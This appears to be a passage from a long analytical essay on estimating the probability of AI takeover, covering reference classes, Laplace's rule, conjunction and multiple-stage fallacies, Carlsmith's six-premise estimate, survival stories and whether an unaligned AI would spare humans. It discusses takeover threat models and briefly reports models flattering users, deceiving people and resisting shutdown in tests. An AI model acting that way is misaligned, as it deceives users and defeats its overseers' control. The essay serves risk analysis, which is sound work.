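Of the three reference classes, deployed models are the most similar to a future unaligned AI in how developers make them. Optimists point out that these models are mostly polite and helpful and that their moral judgments usually match common sense. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the models also flatter users, and see this as a sign that the models have learned to do whatever earns a thumbs-up instead of what is good for the user.

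Carlsmith thinks that people worried about AI often use evidence from existing systems selectively. If a chatbot's bizarre behaviour is evidence that alignment is hard, the lack of more such incidents must be evidence that it is easier. In 2025 he also observed that when models deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they mostly did so for reasons a human could recognise, such as finishing a task or staying helpful. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model pursuing a strange long-term goal. Barnett and colleagues make the stronger claim that the examples in the book fit human drives better than alien ones.

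Evidence from existing AI systems bears more directly on future AI than evidence from animals does, but it mostly concerns behaviour rather than motives. A model that flatters users may want approval, or may just have a habit of flattery. Almost none of these models had a realistic opportunity to take control, so the fact that they haven't is weak evidence of what they would do if they could.

### How human-like safe motives need to be

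In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a reply to the book, Carlsmith argues that even a high rate of strange motives wouldn't by itself make catastrophe likely. By "human-like" he means built from human concepts, so an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would qualify if its concept of a paperclip matched ours. He finds it quite plausible that advanced AIs will have motives that aren't human-like in this sense. He also grants that if an AI optimised the world extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals, the result would be roughly worthless to us.

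He answers that developers don't have to build an AI like that, and can aim for one that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power. Whether it does so depends mainly on how it judges actions, and less on which outcomes it prefers. For example, someone with a strict rule against lying rejects a statement because it is a lie, even if refusing now means telling five lies later.

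Carlsmith thinks such motives can tolerate more error. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. This difference would make the second AI dangerous only if schmonesty, unlike honesty, permitted it to seize power in a situation where it could. He compares this to recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, which is usually possible with a slightly wrong concept of a cat. Producing the most cat-like image possible would require a much more accurate concept.

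Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a huge mix of preferences, at least one of which will be impossible to satisfy fully, so that the AI always wants more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over, but that its aversion to certain actions, or to the risk of failure, could outweigh that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion follows more easily if taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, which Carlsmith thinks is a poor assumption for systems of intermediate ability.

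He admits several difficulties. An AI that refuses to lie might find a way to take control without lying. A rule might carry too little weight to stop the AI, or so much that it becomes useless. Strange motives also make behaviour harder to predict and could lead to scheming. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives is extremely dangerous, and hopes that earlier systems will help researchers find an alternative.

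Carlsmith is right that a base rate for strange motives can't stand in for a base rate for takeover. The human case is evidence only about strange motives, since it shows a mind wanting something other than what it was selected for. His own evidence has a similar gap, because the good behaviour he cites comes mostly from models that couldn't have seized power anyway. The grader claim also has a gap, because an AI could want marks and still have something that would stop it from taking control to get them.

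### Laplace's rule and samples of one

Laplace's rule of succession turns a small count into a probability. If something happened in s out of n trials, the probability that it happens in the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that the trials are independent given some fixed underlying rate p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally probable at the start. After one success, each value of p has a weight proportional to p. The probability of another success is the average of p under those weights, which is

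∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. One case in one trial therefore gives 2/3, and no cases in one trial gives 1/3. With no trials at all, the rule gives 1/2.

By this rule, the single case of humans gives a probability of 2/3 that a mind selected for one thing will want something else. Reaching 99% would take 98 such cases with no exceptions, so Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty has to come from their other arguments.

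The rule also gives the same result regardless of a claim's content. No human wants genetic fitness above all else, so "the AI wants what it was selected for" gets 1/3. But "the AI wants what it was selected for and would take control to get it" also gets 1/3, although it adds a second condition. A version of the rule for k exclusive possibilities uses (s + 1) / (n + k). With the seven possible motives listed for the grader claim, one observed case of a motive would raise its probability from 1/7 to 2/8, or 25%, so the result again depends on how someone divides the list.

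A forecaster with a different starting view can express it by adding imaginary earlier cases, *a* for the claim and *b* against it. The formula then becomes (*s* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*). Laplace's rule sets *a* and *b* to 1.

| Starting estimate | Imaginary cases for and against | After one real case for | After one real case against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (Laplace) | 1 and 1 | 67% | 33% |
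| 10% | 1 and 9 | 18% | 9% |
| 1% | 1 and 99 | 2% | 1% |
| 90% | 9 and 1 | 91% | 82% |

After one real case for the claim, the estimates still range from 2% to 91%, almost as widely as before.

A single case can shift a forecaster's estimate much more if they expect all cases to turn out alike. Someone who starts at 1%, with only 0.01 imaginary cases for the claim and 0.99 against, would jump to about 50% after one real case in its favour. This is part of the disagreement over evolution. Contraception is strong evidence if it reveals a general law about optimisation but hardly any if it reflects a peculiarity of genomes, and counting cases can't settle which it is.

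The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose ten AI models have had a million conversations in total and none has tried to take control. Counting conversations gives a probability of about one in a million for the next conversation. Counting models gives 1/12, or about 8%, for the next model, or 1/3 if the ten are so similar that they amount to one trial. If none of the models had a real opportunity to take control, there were no trials.

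### Combining several weak classes

No reference class is good enough alone, so a forecaster may want to use several, but the classes overlap. Much of the evidence that AIs inherit human characters comes from the behaviour of deployed models, so "models resemble people" and "models behave well" are partly the same observation. The human sweet tooth also appears twice, as a failure of evolution and as part of the reward system that shapes people during their lifetimes.

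Counting the same similarity twice can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1:9, or 10%, and three analogies each seem to favour it by 3 to 1 (again, invented figures). If the analogies are independent, the odds rise to 27:9, or 75%. If two of them rest on the same similarity, the odds rise only to 9:9, or 50%. If all three do, the odds rise only to 3:9, or 25%. Before multiplying, it helps to write down why each analogy should apply to the AI and to merge any that have the same reason.

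A more cautious method is to count each class as a fraction of a case, according to how relevant it seems. The table does this with invented weights for one part of the grader claim, that the AI wants high marks for their own sake.

| Class | What it suggests | Cases for | Cases against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution | Humans don't want genetic fitness for its own sake | 0 | 0.2 |
| Selective breeding | Unclear what a dog wants when it pleases its owner | 0 | 0 |
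| Human lifetimes | Most people want more than their own reinforcement, but addicts come close | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Human text and deployed models, merged | Models flatter users, but few characters live for marks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A forecaster who began at 10%, with one imaginary case for and nine against, would move to 1.6/11.7, or about 14%. One who began with Laplace's 50% would move to 1.6/3.7, or about 43%. The difference comes entirely from their starting points, since they agree about every class in the table.

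## Multiplying the probabilities of separate assumptions

The base rates in the last section concerned only one part of the grader claim, that an unaligned AI would want high marks for their own sake. Another part is that the AI would take control from humans to secure those marks. To get a probability for the whole claim, a forecaster has to combine the probabilities of its parts, usually by multiplying them. People tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed claim when they judge it all at once, but multiplying can produce a figure that is far too low.

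### The conjunction rule and the chain rule

A conjunction is a claim that is true only if each of several parts is true. It can't be more probable than any one of its parts:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

This holds because every case in which A and B are both true is also a case in which A is true. The exact probability comes from the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

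Each factor after the first is the probability of one part of the claim given that the earlier parts are true. A detail that is nearly certain given the earlier parts barely lowers the probability of the whole claim, while one with a 50% chance halves it. So the number of details matters less than how doubtful each one is given the earlier ones.

### Why detailed stories seem more likely

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it, a mistake called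 the conjunction fallacy. The description sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so the students seem to have judged how well each option resembled Linda.

Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". That explanation works less well for another experiment, in which 125 students bet on a die with four green faces (G) and two red ones (R). The die would be rolled 20 times, and students would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in the results. The options were RGRRR, GRGRRR and GRRRRR. Most students (65%) chose GRGRRR, which has the largest share of greens. But at any given point in the rolls, GRGRRR has a probability of about 0.5%, compared with about 0.8% for RGRRR. GRGRRR is RGRRR with a green in front, so anyone who wins with it would also have won with RGRRR. When the researchers presented this argument, 76% of people accepted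 it and switched.

Yudkowsky (2006) collected these results, and others about forecasts, in a message to a mailing list. Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of professional analysts at a forecasting conference about possible events in 1983. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations, and gave a significantly higher figure. Students likewise gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people than to a flood anywhere in North America drowning that many.

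Business students about to travel to Bangkok showed the same pattern when researchers asked what they would pay for terrorism insurance. They offered an average of $7.44 to cover the whole trip, $13.90 to cover the flights both ways, and $17.19 to cover only the flight home.

In these last three experiments each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The analysts who read about Poland may have learned of a plausible cause that hadn't occurred to the others, just as unpacking a list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten, so their figure could have been reasonable and the other group's too low. Some may also have estimated how probable a break in relations would be if the Soviet Union invaded, without allowing for the chance that it wouldn't. Either way, the two groups' figures can't both be right.

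Yudkowsky thought that futurists often make this mistake. For example, "someone will create AI" must be at least as probable as "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain", although the longer version may sound more convincing because it explains how. His essay *Burdensome Details* (2007) advises readers to feel each added detail as a burden on the story. But he admitted that the number of details alone proves little, since a physics textbook is full of them. A critic has to show that a particular detail is doubtful.

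People can easily make this mistake with the grader claim because each step gives the AI a motive for the next, so the full story is easier to believe than the claim alone that the AI wants marks.

### The grader claim in three parts

The assumptions behind the grader claim can be condensed into three, with invented probabilities for an unaligned AI trained mainly by reinforcement learning:

- It seeks high marks as a final goal (0.3).
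- If so, it would take control to secure them, given a good chance of success (0.2).
- If both are true, its desire for marks would survive reflection, meaning that it would still want them after thinking carefully about its own goals (0.5).

The probability of the whole claim is then

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

This is correct only if the forecaster assumed the earlier parts when judging the later ones. If the forecaster instead got the 0.2 and the 0.5 by thinking about unaligned AIs in general, the product may be wrong because the three parts may be correlated. An AI that pursues any goal single-mindedly is more likely to meet all three conditions. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a fifth of unaligned AIs are single-minded, the rest are loose collections of habits, and the three parts are independent within each kind.

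| Kind of AI | Share of all | Seeks marks | Would take control | Motive survives reflection | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-minded | 20% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 50.4% |
| Loose collection of habits | 80% | 20% | 5% | 40% | 0.4% |
| All unaligned AIs | 100% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 10.4% |

The bottom row has the same 30%, 20% and 50% as before, but the claim is now true of 10.4% of the AIs instead of 3%. The chain rule also gives this answer if the forecaster uses the right conditional probabilities. Of the AIs that seek marks, 40% would take control, and of those, 87% would keep the motive on reflection. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.4 and 0.87 gives about 10.4%.

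Correlation can also lower the result. An AI clever enough to plan a takeover might be especially likely to examine its goals and decide that marks are pointless. If only 10% of such AIs kept the motive, the claim's probability would be 0.6%. If we know only the three overall figures and not how the parts are related, the probability could be anything from 0% to 20%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

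Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting a claim into many stages, underestimating the probability of each, and multiplying these estimates to get a figure that is too low. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's account in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

One cause is failing to update enough on the earlier stages. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver argued that Donald Trump was unlikely to win the Republican nomination because he would have to get through a series of stages, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived several stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the next one should rise.

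Another cause is that people dislike giving very high probabilities. Someone who gives 80% to each of ten necessary stages ends up with 11% for the whole claim, or 1% if there are twenty stages. For a claim with twenty stages to have a 90% chance, the stages must average about 99.5%, which few people would give to a single step in an argument about the future.

The list may also include unnecessary stages. In the grader claim, the AI might take control before reflecting on its goals, and the claim would then be true whatever the AI decided later. If the AI would always take control first, the forecaster should drop the reflection stage, which doubles the probability from 3% to 6%.

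A list of assumptions can also leave out other routes to the same result. This matters more for a broad claim such as "an unaligned AI would take control", which many motives could make true, than for the grader claim, which specifies the motive.

Multiplying too many middling probabilities can make a disaster look too likely as well as too unlikely. Harms imagines a forecaster who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and gives each year a 99% chance of survival. This implies a 63% chance that everyone dies, but the forecaster may have chosen 99% for a year like 2093 only because it sounded reasonable.

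### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a well-known example of this method. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability that such systems would seek power in unintended ways and thereby cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

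| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
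| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith didn't treat the 5% as precise. Low and high figures for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

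He discussed the multiple-stage fallacy himself. As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check was weak, because he had made the two sets of figures agree and, as he admitted, was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

When he posted a draft for discussion, as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter objected that 5% for a catastrophe means 95% confidence that there won't be one. The commenter thought the world already looked like one heading for such a catastrophe, and asked what it would have to look like to justify a higher figure. The commenter guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy had made the estimate too low.

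Carlsmith answered that he would give a higher figure if, for example, there were many experts with models as good as those in climate science, or people with a record of predicting such events decades ahead. He also compared the objection to defending Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. The world would look just as it does now if Bob were about to be right, but that is no reason to believe him.

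Carlsmith argued that assessing a claim without splitting it into separate assumptions can hide how many things it requires. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, for example if someone built dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. But he didn't think such routes accounted for more than about half of the risk, and even half would raise his total only from 5% to 10%.

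Another commenter suggested that the method could still go wrong when people are competently trying to do something. The main uncertainty may then be how hard the task is and how much effort they make, which affects every step. A forecaster who treats the steps separately will underestimate the chance of success, and would do better to think about difficulty and effort directly.

A similar problem may affect the 40% for the fifth premise. By that point, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith thought the world might still respond effectively, but a world that let things go that far probably responds badly to warnings. Raising the 40% to 70% for this reason would give a total of about 9%. Treating the first two premises as certain instead would give about 10%, and making both changes would give about 17%. All of these changes keep the method, which supports Carlsmith's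 view that the disagreement is mostly about the premises.

Estimating the risk as a single figure doesn't seem to produce more agreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites such estimates from 1,321 AI researchers. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The researchers weren't answering exactly Carlsmith's question, but nothing in their median suggests that dividing the question made his figure unusually low.

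### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a lower figure in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed five ways to avoid disaster and estimated how likely each was to work if the others had failed.

| Way to avoid disaster | Chance that it works | Chance that all so far fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
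| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better ways to align them | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AIs aren't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog found even a 2.6% risk horrifying and thought the world should do much more about it. But he thought the book's near-certainty was unjustified, partly because its argument had so many disputed steps.

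Harms replied that the estimate has all the problems Yudkowsky described. Bentham's Bulldog had said that he conditioned on the failure of the earlier stages, but he also defended his figures by taking "the outside view on each step". Harms thinks these are incompatible, because someone imagining a world in which several safeguards have already failed has to use the details of that world and can't rely on a general sense that the future is uncertain.

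Bentham's Bulldog gives better alignment methods a 70% chance of working. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he expects, so other methods are also more likely to fail. If he lowered the last three chances of avoiding disaster from 70%, 60% and 20% to 50%, 40% and 10% (invented figures), the probability of disaster would rise from 2.6% to 7.3%.

Harms also pointed to routes that the five stages leave out. One dangerous AI might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were aligned. People might gradually lose power through competition with AIs, without any AI attempting a takeover. People might also use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a risk that Bentham's Bulldog estimated separately at 8%.

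He also objected to counting the chance that nobody builds superintelligence as a reason for optimism, since one possible reason is that people take the danger seriously and ban it. The book's title is also about what happens if someone does build it. Without the first stage, Bentham's Bulldog's figure is 2.9%, so this objection changes the estimate's meaning more than its size.

Bentham's Bulldog argued in defence that people can err in both directions. They can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough stages and understating their confidence in each one, but they can also forget to multiply the probabilities when an argument needs many things to be true. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful.

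People may use the fallacy's name to dismiss any breakdown whose result they dislike. The chain rule is a theorem, so a wrong answer must come from the probabilities or from the list of stages. Someone who alleges the fallacy should be able to say which probability is too low, which stage is unnecessary or which route is missing. Harms does this for Bentham's Bulldog's estimate. A critic who can't may still have good reason to distrust the result, but hasn't shown that multiplying caused the problem.

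### Which side needs more things to happen

The conjunction rule counts against whoever makes the more specific claim. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, one commenter thought this was plainly the side that predicts disaster. Most events as specific as an AI permanently taking power from humanity never happen, and people take this one seriously only because of an argument. That argument holds only if people can build such an AI by the date in question, they choose to build it, and it then decides to disempower them.

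Predictions of safety can also be full of details. Yudkowsky's example was an assurance that nanotechnology will never cause a catastrophic war. It depended on a UN commission developing the technology first and keeping it from spreading until a perfect defence existed, and on this situation lasting indefinitely. The assurance fails if any of these assumptions is wrong.

People can describe the same situation by saying that disaster requires every safeguard to fail, or that survival requires every powerful AI to be safe in every year, so the wording doesn't settle which outcome has the more demanding conditions. The disagreement is about how safeguards work. If one good safeguard can make up for the failure of the others, many things have to go wrong for disaster to happen. But if a single failure anywhere is fatal, survival needs many things to go right.

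When a claim names a specific motive, it is clearer that the claim has more details than its denial. The grader claim is false if any one of its parts is false. But an unaligned AI without that motive isn't necessarily safe, because many other motives could also be dangerous.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to shift the burden of proof by asking how humanity would survive. They consider a period of a few thousand years, and count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to control their own lives as failures to survive. They describe four survival stories:

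- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- In the alignment story, extremely powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- In the oversight story, people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy humanity.

"AI Survival Stories" argues that each story about how humanity survives AI has its own difficulties. Huge investments and steady progress make a technical plateau doubtful, and a lasting ban would need rivals to cooperate even though each could gain by breaking it. AIs may compete with people for resources, which would give them a reason to harm us. Oversight would have to remain reliable for a very long time, while developers kept using any extra safety as a reason to build more powerful systems.

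The paper focuses on survival, but it multiplies the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table gives some of the paper's combinations.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
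| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their probabilities that each story works differ by only a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable and that the risk is probably at least 5%. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% would have to give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk to 5% or below.

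Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that for someone with no evidence either way, the links between the layers make the risk higher than it first appears. For example, suppose someone gives each story the moderate optimist's 50% chance because they have no idea whether AI is easy to control. If it is easy, each story might fail only 20% of the time, and if it is hard, 80% of the time. Each story would still have an overall chance of 50%, but all four would fail together about 21% of the time instead of 6.25%. To use the method properly, the person would have to lower the chance of each later story on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed.

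In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc accepts that the framework is useful but thinks the case against the alignment story leaves out necessary steps. Nation states have conflicting goals and pursue them over long periods, yet this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Like Thorstad, he separates the claim that power is useful for many goals from the much less plausible claim that AIs would seek power even if doing so would destroy humanity.

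He also questions their evidence. They cite a list of AI systems that found unintended ways to score well, but about half of its examples are older than the training method they are criticising, and many involve quite different methods. One of Shah and colleagues' examples of unintended goals is a system that asked users unnecessary questions before doing simple sums, which is very different from wanting to destroy humanity.

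Cappelen and colleagues reply that they needed only to show that the strong optimist is too confident, and never meant to prove that alignment would fail. They argue that countries deter one another because their powers are comparable, whereas people might have no way to deter a far stronger AI. They also divide the argument about power into three steps: whether an AI will seek power and self-preservation, whether people will treat it very badly, and whether catastrophe will follow if both happen. For their purposes, this argument only has to lower the chance of alignment by a few percentage points.

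That answer counts against a 90% chance of alignment, but it doesn't support the pessimist's 10%. Svarc's missing steps matter much more for the 10% estimate, because the argument for it has to show that destruction is likely, not just possible. Similarly, an argument about motives can show that 0.1% is too low a probability for the grader claim without giving a reason to put it at 50%.

### Upper and lower limits

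A list of survival stories may be incomplete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a world where people don't oversee the AIs, but humanity survives because many powerful, misaligned AIs prevent one another from taking over. Someone who hasn't thought of this possibility will overestimate the risk. Adding "any other way to survive" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of something nobody has imagined is hard to estimate.

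Dung points out that arguments like Carlsmith's have the opposite weakness, since they may miss some of the ways disaster could happen. So listing the ways humanity could survive gives an upper limit on the risk, and listing the ways it could be destroyed gives a lower limit. He recommends using both. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper limit, but think the true risk is probably not far below it. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter may have missed a reason the friend would stay away, but has covered most of the likely ones. The comparison may be too generous, because hosts have seen many guests fail to turn up, while nobody has seen what happens after people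 build a superintelligence. The limit also depends on accurate probabilities. If a forecaster underestimates how often safeguards fail together, the true risk could be higher than the supposed upper limit.

### Checking whether a breakdown is fair

A forecaster can check a breakdown by estimating the parts in a different order, since the chain rule should give the same answer either way. For the grader claim, the first two parts gave 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. The forecaster could instead estimate what share of unaligned AIs would take control for any reason, then what share of those would do it for marks. Estimates of 40% and 20% would give 8%, which is close enough to 6%. Estimates of 40% and 1% would give 0.4%, and the forecaster would have to work out which pair of estimates to believe.

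It also helps to imagine that the earlier assumptions are true. Before judging whether an AI would take control to get marks, the forecaster could imagine researchers announcing that they had found an AI that wanted marks above all else. If this news would change the forecaster's view of how AIs work in general, the later probabilities should reflect that.

A breakdown is unfair if it divides only the claim that the forecaster doubts. The grader claim was one of seven possibilities about which motive would prevail, and the forecaster could also divide each of the other six into three parts. The seven results should add up to 100%. If they add up to only 30%, the multiplication has made all seven look too improbable, and the grader claim's 3% is a tenth of the total. About 10% would then be a better starting point, unless the forecaster can explain why the missing 70% belongs to the other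 six.

Dung's two limits apply to a motive in the same way. Suppose the forecaster lists specific ways training could make the grader claim true and gives them a combined probability of 2%. The forecaster then lists specific ways it could be false, such as the AI wanting marks only for its current task, and gives these a combined probability of 90%. The probability of the claim should be between 2% and 10%. If the first total were 12%, the two would add up to more than 100%, and the forecaster would have to lower at least one of them.

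## A worked dispute over whether an unaligned AI would spare humans

The numbers for the grader claim are only illustrative, but researchers have used actual estimates to argue about another detailed claim, that an unaligned AI with full power over the world would care enough about humans to leave them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is very unlikely. Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, think it could easily go either way. Both sides expect that an AI with no reason to spare humans would probably kill them, so they disagree mostly about whether it would have such a reason.

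### What would count as sparing humans

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He counts people as dead if the AIs turn them into very different people without their informed consent. He counts copying a person's mind into a computer as death only if the person would object even after thinking it over.

Soares is stricter about what counts as survival. If an AI replaced humanity with an imitation it liked better, he would say it had killed us. He also thinks most people would call it death if the AI destroyed their bodies and kept a recording of their brains. The two men could therefore expect the same future and give different probabilities for survival.

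The claim as worded is true only if the AI itself wants humans to live. Greenblatt's main figure also covers AIs that spare humans because somebody else rewards them for it.

### How little caring it would take

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gives several reasons why an indifferent AI would be deadly. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. If it enclosed the Sun to collect all the sunlight, the Earth would freeze. People left to themselves might also build a second superintelligence that could rival the first.

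In a comment on the essay, Christiano agreed that an AI could gain something by killing everyone, but asked how much. He thinks the main danger is that very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate. To keep the Earth habitable, an AI would have to slow down, probably by closer to a month than a year. Distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach, so the delay would leave the AI able to reach fewer of them. He estimates the total loss at between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually have.

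A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people spend far more than that to protect the environment, and would spend more than that to treat fictional characters well or respect gods they don't believe in.

Greenblatt's figures are similar. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. He thinks this would use well under a billionth of its resources. Keeping the Earth in good condition would take more, but probably still less than a billionth, and keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth.

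Yudkowsky also arrives at a small number in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. He also argues that people couldn't earn the sunlight by working for the AI unless they could produce more with it than the AI could. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but it wasn't worth feeding them.

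So the two sides roughly agree that sparing humans would take only a small share of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky is right that the AI would still need a motive to give up that share. But a weaker motive would be enough, and that affects the prior a great deal, since "cares about humans more than anything else" and "would give up a billionth of its resources for them" are very different claims.

Sparing humans could be a much bigger disadvantage for an AI that had rivals. A few days' delay makes almost no difference to a whole civilisation, but it could make one side lose a war. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover, and puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%.

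### The case for a figure near zero

Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The caring has to last after the AI becomes extremely capable and examines its own goals, and he doesn't think developers know how to make any particular concern last through that.

He and Yudkowsky also argue that humans became kind by an unusual route. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on their book's website, traces empathy to the habit of predicting others by imagining oneself in their place, a shortcut that language models lack. Imagining someone else's pain used some of the same machinery as feeling pain, which is why people wince when they see a rock land on somebody's toe.

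Other accidents also shaped human kindness. Our ancestors formed alliances before they could work out exactly who was related to whom, so evolution gave them a fairly general goodwill. Aliens who were better at arithmetic might have learned to help only relatives, in proportion to shared genes. Culture mattered too. Yudkowsky and Soares think the belief that God made everyone equal played a large part in ending slavery, and they aren't sure people would have reached the same conclusion without it. They wouldn't be shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they expect kindness to be much rarer in AIs than in aliens.

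Training might reward an AI for behaving cooperatively, but Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) lists other ways to get the benefits of being kind. An agent could build a reputation for honesty, let others inspect its thoughts, or merge with its allies. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* says it isn't clear that kindness would appear again even if someone reran evolution on primates.

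Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that cared slightly about humans could easily care in the wrong way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might also hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, nudge their development toward something it preferred, or decide that nematodes are people and build a paradise for them.

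These are examples, not predictions, but they show how much depends on the wording of the claim. The nematode case would probably go badly for humans, but in several of the others humans are still alive, in a future that Yudkowsky and Soares would consider terrible. Those cases are good evidence that a slightly caring AI wouldn't give people a good future, but they don't count against the weaker claim that it would leave people alive.

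### Starting from the one kind of mind we know

Christiano's reply depends on defining kindness narrowly, as caring at least a little about what existing weaker agents want, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a large sacrifice. He thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on such kindness. He understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. That would be less than a millionth of the share he expects from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

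Soares restated the argument to check that he had understood it. Humans ended up caring a little about what other creatures want. They are the only such minds we have seen, so we might start with about a 50% chance that it will happen again. Arguments about the peculiar history of human kindness might bring that down to 10%, but they shouldn't bring it down to 0.1%, especially for such a weak preference.

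Lowering the probability of kindness from 50% to 10% takes a little over three bits of evidence, and lowering it from 50% to 0.1% takes about ten. The argument is that a plausible story about tribes and empathy might provide three bits but can't provide ten, because nobody has tested the story on a second species.

The restatement may also be more pessimistic than Christiano. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says he could see the probability that an AI cares a bit falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

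The starting figure of 50% is uncertain because it rests on a sample of one, and Laplace's rule would have given 2/3. A more specific worry is that we ask about kindness only because we happen to be kind, like someone who shoots at a barn and then paints a target round the hole. Christiano thinks this objection would be fair if the question were whether AIs will enjoy art, since humans would be asking because they like art. But he expects any species that built a powerful AI, kind or not, to want to know whether it would kill them. That seems right, so the human case is a fair sample of one, but it is a sample of evolved minds, and its relevance to trained ones is a separate question.

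Soares changed his view slightly during the exchange, coming to think there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an unaligned AI would keep existing humans and alter them to suit itself. He also admitted that he hadn't tried to quantify his confidence that people would simply end up dead, and wasn't sure he would go above 90%. That is much less confident than "everyone dies" suggests.

### Whether kindness is rare unless something explains it

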